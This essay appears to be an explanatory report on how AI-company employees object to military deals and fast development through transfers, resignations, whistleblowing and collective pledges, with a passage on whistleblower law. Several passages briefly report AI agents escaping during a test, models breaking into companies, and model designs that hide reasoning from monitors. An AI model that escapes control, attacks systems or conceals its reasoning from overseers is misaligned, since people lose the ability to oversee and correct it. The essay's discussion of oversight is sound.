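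After OpenAI signed its deal, Altman told staff that the Pentagon would make the operational decisions. Employees might approve of one military action and disapprove of another, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that" (Newser, *Altman to OpenAI Staff*, 2026). An employee could accept this and still ask not to work on military products. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal in March. Marx (2026) reports that she planned to keep working on robots and other physical AI.

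Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent Google from signing. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recalls thinking that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, but might listen to one star. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought Google could more easily break up a larger group, for example by offering some of its senior members $15 million retention bonuses.

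Turner took holiday to write a 25-page proposal. Experts on military and surveillance law praised it. It included contract language and a seven-member review body, which would reserve two seats for Google's cloud business and could delay a deal for at most ten days. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, referred him to senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment of the proposal. News of Google's deal broke on 27 April 2026. Turner found he could do no more work for the company and left without another job.

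Colleagues who stay often say they can do more good if they have a say in decisions. Turner replies that Google's deal contained no binding limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance, even though senior people with stated ethical commitments worked there. That is good evidence that they had little influence on this contract. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and that an ethics review apparently led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract. An engineer who believes democracies need military AI could also stay with a clear conscience.

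When Turner published his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security. Mayrhofer described himself as a pacifist and said he would not work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare, according to Business Today (2026). By August, multiple employees had publicly said they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Dean also left that month, but Turner notes that no public information shows the deal was the reason.

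More than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing the deal, so resignations seem to have been much rarer than one might expect from the 2019 survey. The comparison is rough, because the survey question was about an organisation deciding to work on autonomous weapons, while Google agreed to supply a general-purpose model that the Pentagon might use for such weapons. Some people may also have refused tasks or moved teams without telling anyone outside the company.

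### Moving to another team

Suppose the Anthropic engineer with 20,000 options refuses to train models to hack and asks to work on the company's own security. Unless the contract says otherwise, the engineer can change projects and the options will keep vesting. If the company instead fires the engineer after two years, the engineer forfeits the unvested half. Promotions and future grants are harder to protect, as Pierce's experience suggests.

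It seems fair for reassigned objectors to keep their salary, since they still do a full job. Equity is more awkward because they will profit if the work they refused succeeds. If the hacking project raises Anthropic's value by 2%, the engineer's shares gain:

20,000 × $83 × 2% = $33,200

Profiting in this way isn't complicity, and an engineer who is uncomfortable with the money could give it away without leaving the company.

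Companies have offered to help employees move teams, but this falls short of a right to refuse. In *Technology and the US military* (2018), Microsoft told employees who didn't want to work on certain projects that it supported "talent mobility" and that its HR staff would help them look for other jobs. It didn't promise that a suitable job would exist.

DeepMind's London staff want a union agreement that gives them the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Employees told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that management's legal position is that staff can bargain over hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. A sought-after researcher could instead ask for a refusal clause in their employment contract before signing it, since the *Pierce* judges left employees free to enforce express terms.

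Whether a move resolves the objection depends on what the engineer objects to. If they think it is wrong to teach a model to attack computers, moving to defensive work may be enough. If they think the company should not build its next model at all, moving from hacking to pretraining would make matters worse, because pretraining improves the model's abilities in general. A move to payroll would greatly reduce their contribution, but they would still help the company run.

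Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, which was already far from military work. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October 2026. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she could no longer stand working for a company that was going to help kill people. She had also come to believe that racing to deploy general-purpose AI would do more harm than good, and a transfer within DeepMind could not have answered either objection.

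A transfer can also satisfy what integrity requires without reducing the danger. The engineer stops training models to hack, but if they move to the security team and a security engineer takes their place on the hacking project, the company has the same number of people on each.

### What contractors can refuse

A contractor who dislikes a task can often decline it, particularly if the intermediary offers work one piece at a time. But *Pierce* protects employees, so a contractor who loses work after refusing would generally have to rely on the contract. Giving a moral reason may be risky, since it could mark the contractor as difficult. Someone who needs the income might sensibly say only that they are unavailable. This keeps them out of the work, but it isn't conscientious objection, because nobody learns that they object.

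Contractors also can't object to a purpose they don't know about. The chemist who can't tell what a question is for might be willing to help test a model for danger but refuse to help train it. An intermediary that can't name its client could still tell contractors whether the work is for training or testing and whether it involves weapons, and let them opt out of any of these kinds of work without losing other tasks. A rare specialist could ask for this in the contract. Someone who labels ordinary data probably couldn't negotiate it alone, so the AI company would have to require it of every intermediary it hires.

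## Resigning, warning the public and organising

An engineer who objects to one project may be able to change teams, but one who objects to what the whole company is trying to build has to leave or try to change the company. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice includes complaining to a manager, signing a letter and going to the newspapers. In his account, loyal people put off leaving and try harder to improve the organisation.

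When people leave an organisation, there can be less pressure on it to improve. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though shippers could send their goods by lorry. He concluded that the customers who would have complained loudest had left, and that the railways could manage without their money. An AI company could get worse in the same way if its most worried employees leave first. But the possibility of leaving can also give employees' complaints more weight, since managers have more reason to listen to someone they might lose.

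Hirschman also pointed out that people can't fully leave an organisation whose product affects everyone. Someone who dislikes a brand of toothpaste can switch and no longer be affected by it, but an engineer who quits an AI company is as exposed to its next model as before. Quitting ends the engineer's contribution, which may be enough if complicity is the main worry. An engineer who also wants to reduce the danger usually has to speak up, from inside the company or outside it.

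### Three departures

Jacob Coxon spent about three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reports that he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest. But he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in posts that said the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more realistic. He thought preventing a global race might take a step as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

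In November, Coxon joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. He said in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) that he would ideally do safety research but didn't think there was enough time, and that only political action would slow the companies. He planned to work for a non-profit. Ten days before the protest, at Stanford, he had called his OpenAI shares "blood money" and admitted that he liked money. He promised to donate their whole value only after people mocked him online. This makes him less admirable, but it doesn't make his description of the two companies less accurate.

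Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August and had meant to explain why later, but Coxon's resignation prompted him to write sooner. Benton thinks that even holding AI progress at its present pace, rather than the faster pace the companies want, could be a win. He doubts that governments will find the will to do this while outsiders can't see what is happening, because a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He chose to join METR, the independent evaluator, to help change that. He wants companies to report near misses as well as incidents, and independent assessors to check their safety frameworks against minimum standards.

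David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in early October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026), he argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, and that its failures were becoming more serious as its models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one human error can't cause a disaster. The comparison has limits, because nuclear engineers know much more about how a reactor can fail than AI researchers know about their next model. But another layer of protection might have helped when OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert about the escaping agents and let the test continue.

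| | Coxon | Benton | Robinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Pretraining researcher at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Safety researcher at Anthropic | Head of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team |
| Main reason for leaving | Companies are racing towards self-improving AI that none can build responsibly | Competition makes companies neglect safety, and outsiders can't check their work | OpenAI isn't careful enough, given the stakes |
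| Next step | Campaigning, with plans to join a non-profit | A job at METR | None mentioned in Bloomberg's report |
| Visible effect | An audience of over 100 million, public support from colleagues and attention from Congress | A former insider working for an outside evaluator | Press coverage, but no clear change at OpenAI |

Many people paid attention to Coxon, although *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes him as a rank-and-file employee who was little known before he quit. In February, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (Entrepreneur, 2026) noted that Sharma didn't say exactly why he was leaving. Coxon, by contrast, made a specific accusation that was easy to repeat, after a summer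 in which AI models had broken into real companies.

### What followed, and what did not change

Colleagues quickly backed Coxon. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote in a message quoted by The Irish Times. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Staff at several companies urged their executives to pause development.

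Later that week, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the effort. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI.

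Politicians also reacted quickly. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes negotiations over a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that AI companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. But President Trump said existing powers were adequate. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill requiring an emergency off switch for advanced models. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked it, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad rule.

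Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and an NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on more than half of voters' choices. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear in December what Congress would do about AI.

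The companies kept building. According to Nolan, OpenAI had begun on 28 August to train a model much more powerful than its best public one. It released two new models in November, which Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196* along with a more encouraging step. OpenAI published figures on how its models' ability to predict text had improved during pretraining, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using them to measure the pace of progress. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run but went ahead with its record stock-market listing.

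It is hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei might have been planning his essay before Coxon resigned, and he had other reasons to write it. More than 1,000 employees had signed the July letter, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slower pace two days before Coxon's posts. METR had also just published its report on the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon later said the report had shocked him, so it may have prompted both his resignation and the executives' statements.

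The timing still suggests that he made some difference. Staff used his resignation to press executives, who spoke within days. Most plausibly, he made them speak sooner and more publicly about a problem they were already discussing. It is much harder to argue that he slowed a particular training run. Robinson's and Benton's effects are even harder to isolate, because both spoke when the companies already faced intense criticism.

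### The risks of speaking

Employees who speak out can lose their jobs and unvested equity, and those who wait until they have left may still worry about confidentiality agreements, future employers and public attention. Coxon told AFP that he was more frightened about the world than about his own life, but its reporter thought the previous two months had taken a toll on him.

Whistleblowers also risk exposure. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, warns that companies may check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked, since someone agonising over whether to disclose it will probably read it several times. He says another common mistake is to complain internally, be ignored and then report the problem anonymously to outsiders, because the company can guess who did it.

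This advice is awkward for anyone following a professional code, because the responsible first step is usually to tell a manager. An employee who does that may be unable to stay anonymous later. Alexander recommends getting confidential legal advice before doing either, and suggests Psst, a non-profit that helps concerned tech workers. He adds that a lawyer may find options the employee missed, such as threatening to resign unless the company fixes the problem.

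### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had criticised the pace or direction of AI development. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the attack, and Wang had helped with the July letter.

The dispute began over how models reason. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, so people can sometimes notice a harmful plan. Researchers at several companies worried that new designs would do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody could read it. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, says that Balesni and others proposed in August that companies agree to avoid such designs. Balesni said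 he had OpenAI's permission to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with him.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app. A week later, the company fired all three in separate meetings held at the same time.

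OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described, and denied firing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement to NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

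The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and received no written explanation. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. But in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job."

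OpenAI told Wang that it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says the company had failed to remove access she once needed for work, and that she reported it immediately when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from public information. OpenAI has given no details of the breach, and employers often have legal reasons not to discuss individual staff. The researchers can describe what OpenAI told them, but they may not know everything its investigators found. Their history of criticising OpenAI gives the company a possible motive, but Korbak had once posted that he was very happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what it did. Alexander thinks the accusations of leaking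 now seem to be false, but the published evidence does not establish that.

The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may decide it is safest not to talk to evaluators at all. The three asked OpenAI in their open letter to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, make sure people can still monitor its models, and preserve open discussion with other safety researchers, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

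OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. He thinks a better test is whether OpenAI gives staff the clear and reasonable rules for working with outside safety organisations that the letter also requested.

Anthropic and OpenAI still limit evaluators' access. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but told its own staff not to share information about model architectures. OpenAI has tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood Research, though METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could publish. Companies have a real interest in protecting their designs from competitors, but evaluators badly need this information because a model's design determines how well people can monitor it.

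### Whom whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect employees who report that someone has broken the law. This leaves AI employees with a gap in protection, because a company can legally build a model that its own staff think might kill people. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly fills the gap.

California already banned employers from punishing employees for reporting suspected violations of the law to the authorities or to someone at the company who could deal with them. SB 53 created new violations to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a large frontier developer breaks the law if it makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own safety framework. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Any employee, including a pretraining engineer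 or an administrator, can report a breach of these rules.

If nobody has broken the law, SB 53 protects only employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court may have to decide. Robinson would have had a better claim to this protection than Coxon, who worked on pretraining.

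The law also requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An employee would have trouble proving that an untested model could kill 51 people rather than 49. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but LawAI worries that the high threshold will still deter people.

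Whether SB 53 protects an employee depends on whom they tell. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not a post on social media. It wouldn't cover talking only to METR either, though it might cover some of the OpenAI researchers' internal complaints.

An employer that retaliates faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. If the employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the employer has to prove that it would have done the same without the report. This helps in cases like one described in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In January, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting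 to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger involves nothing illegal and would kill far fewer than 50 people. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who realised beforehand that OpenAI's agents might escape and warned the government. It is unclear whether present law would have given that employee any protection.

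The bill has not become law. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and Grassley tried to fast-track the original in September. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A House proposal, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would also ban retaliation. But Obernolte also wants federal rules to replace state laws on frontier safety, so AI staff could lose some of California's protections if Congress replaces them with weaker ones.

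The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers a wider range of people. It protects contractors, job applicants and people working for subcontractors, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. But it mainly covers breaches of specified EU laws, not every serious danger. It is scheduled to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. The directive allows people to go public in some circumstances, such as when the public faces imminent danger. It doesn't apply in Britain, where many Google DeepMind staff work, because Britain left the EU before member states had to put the directive into national law.

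| | Ordinary engineer | Safety researcher | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California law, including SB 53 | Protected when reporting a violation, but perhaps not a legal danger | Probably protected when reporting either | Generally not protected |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protected when reporting a violation or a substantial, specific danger | Same as the engineer | Same as the engineer |
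| EU directive | Protected when reporting breaches of the EU laws it covers | Same as the engineer | Same as the engineer |

California's exclusion of contractors is hard to justify, because companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. A chemist who writes questions at weekends almost certainly couldn't. Even a law that covered contractors like this might not help much, since an intermediary can stop offering the chemist work without giving a reason.

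### Organising without a formal union

Staff who act together are harder to punish than a lone whistleblower. Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged staff who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage.

In November, Alexander made the case for organising. The National Labor Relations Act, the main American law on unions, protects "concerted activity", which can include two or more employees acting together over pay or working conditions, even without an official union. The company can't lawfully fire them for belonging to the group, talking to other members or planning demands. If a majority voted for an official union, the company would have to bargain with it, but the law would place more limits on the union's campaigns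 about other issues. Alexander expects AI staff to prefer an informal group.

The protection excludes independent contractors and supervisors, and senior researchers with real authority over a team may count as supervisors. Employees can strike over working conditions, but the company can hire replacements. If they strike over something unrelated to their work, they lose their protection against dismissal. American law generally doesn't protect people who stay at work but refuse some of their tasks, so a group that declined to build one type of model might be taking a larger legal risk than one that walked out over staffing.

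Alexander points out that many safety demands are also about working conditions. Staff could ask for a larger safety team, better protection for whistleblowers or fair procedures before a dismissal. They could object to recursive self-improvement because it would automate their jobs, an objection that might attract colleagues who don't worry about extinction. The danger of extinction probably wouldn't count as a working condition, because it would harm everyone and not AI staff in particular.

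Alexander thinks the legal details matter less for top researchers, because a company can't easily replace a dozen of them and would want to negotiate. He is probably right, but this doesn't help an administrator or a data labeller. OpenAI's dismissals also suggest that a company may be more willing to lose prominent researchers than he assumes, although it fired only three people.

Groups at different companies could also work together. Suppose Altman tells OpenAI's staff to build a model that is harder to monitor because Anthropic will otherwise do so first. The OpenAI group could ask its counterpart at Anthropic to promise a strike if Anthropic builds one. If both groups agreed, neither company would have to fear that the other would build one first. Executives say they worry that competition law prevents them from making such a deal themselves. Alexander thinks negotiations between workers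 would attract less scrutiny, but admits this example may be borderline legal.

A staff group could be useful even at a company its members trust. Executives struggle to make believable safety promises because nobody inside the company can enforce them. If executives promised, for example, to bring in external evaluators by a certain date, outsiders would have more reason to believe them if staff were ready to protest publicly when the date was missed.

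### A pledge that binds at 30 signatures

Suppose 100 researchers work on a project, and it will slow down only if at least 30 of them stop. Each values the slowdown at 10 and would lose 2 by stopping, through lower pay or risk to their career. Everyone benefits from the slowdown, including those who keep working.

| Number of others who stop | Result for someone who stops | Result for someone who keeps working |
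|---|---|---|
| 28 or fewer | −2 | 0 |
| Exactly 29 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 |
| 30 or more | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 |

A researcher who considers only their own costs and benefits gains from stopping in just one case, when exactly 29 others stop. They should therefore stop only if:

10 × chance that exactly 29 others stop > 2

The chance that exactly 29 of the other 99 researchers will stop has to be above 20%, but if each decides independently, with the same probability of stopping, it is never more than about 9%. So all 100 could want the slowdown and still keep working.

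Now suppose they can sign a pledge to stop work that takes effect only if at least 30 people sign. If only 20 do, nobody stops and nobody pays anything. The −2 in the table becomes 0, and signing is worthwhile if:

8 × chance that exactly 29 others sign > 2 × chance that 30 or more others sign

Take a researcher who sees a 10% chance that exactly 29 others will act and a 20% chance that 30 or more will:

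Stopping without a pledge: 10 × 10% − 2 = −1

Signing the pledge: 8 × 10% − 2 × 20% = +0.4

The pledge turns a bad bet into a good one by removing the risk of acting alone. But some people still have a reason to let others do it. If 30 sign, each signatory gets 8, while the 70 who don't sign get 10. A researcher who becomes more confident in their colleagues, and now sees a 60% chance that 30 or more others will sign, does better by staying off the list:

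8 × 10% − 2 × 60% = −0.4

If too many people reason like this, the pledge never reaches 30 signatures. The organisers could raise the threshold to 100 so that nobody could benefit without signing, but then a single refusal would defeat the pledge.

Signatories may also break their word. If exactly 30 people sign, each has a good reason to stop working, because the slowdown fails if even one of them backs out. If 40 sign, any one of them could keep working and hope that enough others stop. A larger list therefore lets the plan survive a few broken promises, but it also makes each signatory more tempted to break theirs.

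People who care about others have much less reason to free-ride. A researcher who counts the benefit to all 100 colleagues values the slowdown at 1,000, and should stop work even without a pledge if there is more than a 0.2% chance that stopping will decide whether the slowdown happens. Counting everyone else the project puts at risk would make the benefit larger still. Fear of acting alone could still keep this researcher working if they thought almost nobody else would join.

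The organisers would have to keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, or the company could punish the first few people to sign. A lawyer or another trusted outsider could hold the list. The organisers would also have to account for how much each person risks by stopping. An engineer might lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in unvested options, while someone on a work visa might have to leave the country. A fund for those with the least money would make it easier for them to sign.

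Wang guessed that the signatories of the July letter made up 8–10% of staff at frontier AI companies. They risked little by signing it. A pledge that needed 30% would have to attract at least three times that share, and those who joined would have much more to lose. However, a project may depend on a small number of specialists, and if most of them agreed, organisers wouldn't need 30% of the whole company.

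### Objections to collective refusal

A slowdown at one company is worth less if its rivals carry on. In the example, if researchers value it at only 1 because another company will soon build the same model, even the thirtieth person to stop loses by doing so:

1 − 2 = −1

The slowdown could even do harm if it gave the lead to a more reckless company. An agreement between groups at several companies would partly address this risk, and a pledge could take effect only once enough people at each company had signed. But the agreement would still leave out companies where too few people signed. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could build what OpenAI and Anthropic staff refused to build. He hopes a limited agreement would at least give governments a starting point for a wider one.

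Staff who resign or lose their jobs also lose influence over what the company does next. This is a serious objection to Bengio's call for safety-minded researchers to leave, because the people most likely to listen are those who care most about safety. OpenAI no longer employs three of the people who were pushing hardest to keep its models' reasoning readable. A strike avoids this problem if the strikers get their jobs back. It may delay the next model if pretraining researchers take part, but if only safety researchers stop work, the model may arrive on time with less testing.

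Employees can also overestimate how much influence they would lose by resigning. Hirschman observed that officials who disagree with a policy can always tell themselves that things would be worse without them, and that this becomes easier to believe as the policy gets worse.

Automation could make all these plans less effective. Alexander warns that AI systems could start making researchers obsolete as soon as next year. If AI agents could cover for 40 absent researchers in the example, 70 of the 100 would have to stop working before the project slowed down. If agents could do everyone's work, a strike would not slow the project.

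This is a good reason to organise soon, though not necessarily to strike soon. A rushed strike over weak evidence could fail and expose the organisers. Staff could instead agree now on what would make them stop work, such as the company letting AI agents train a more capable model without people reviewing what the agents do. They would have to choose a condition likely to occur while the company still needed them.
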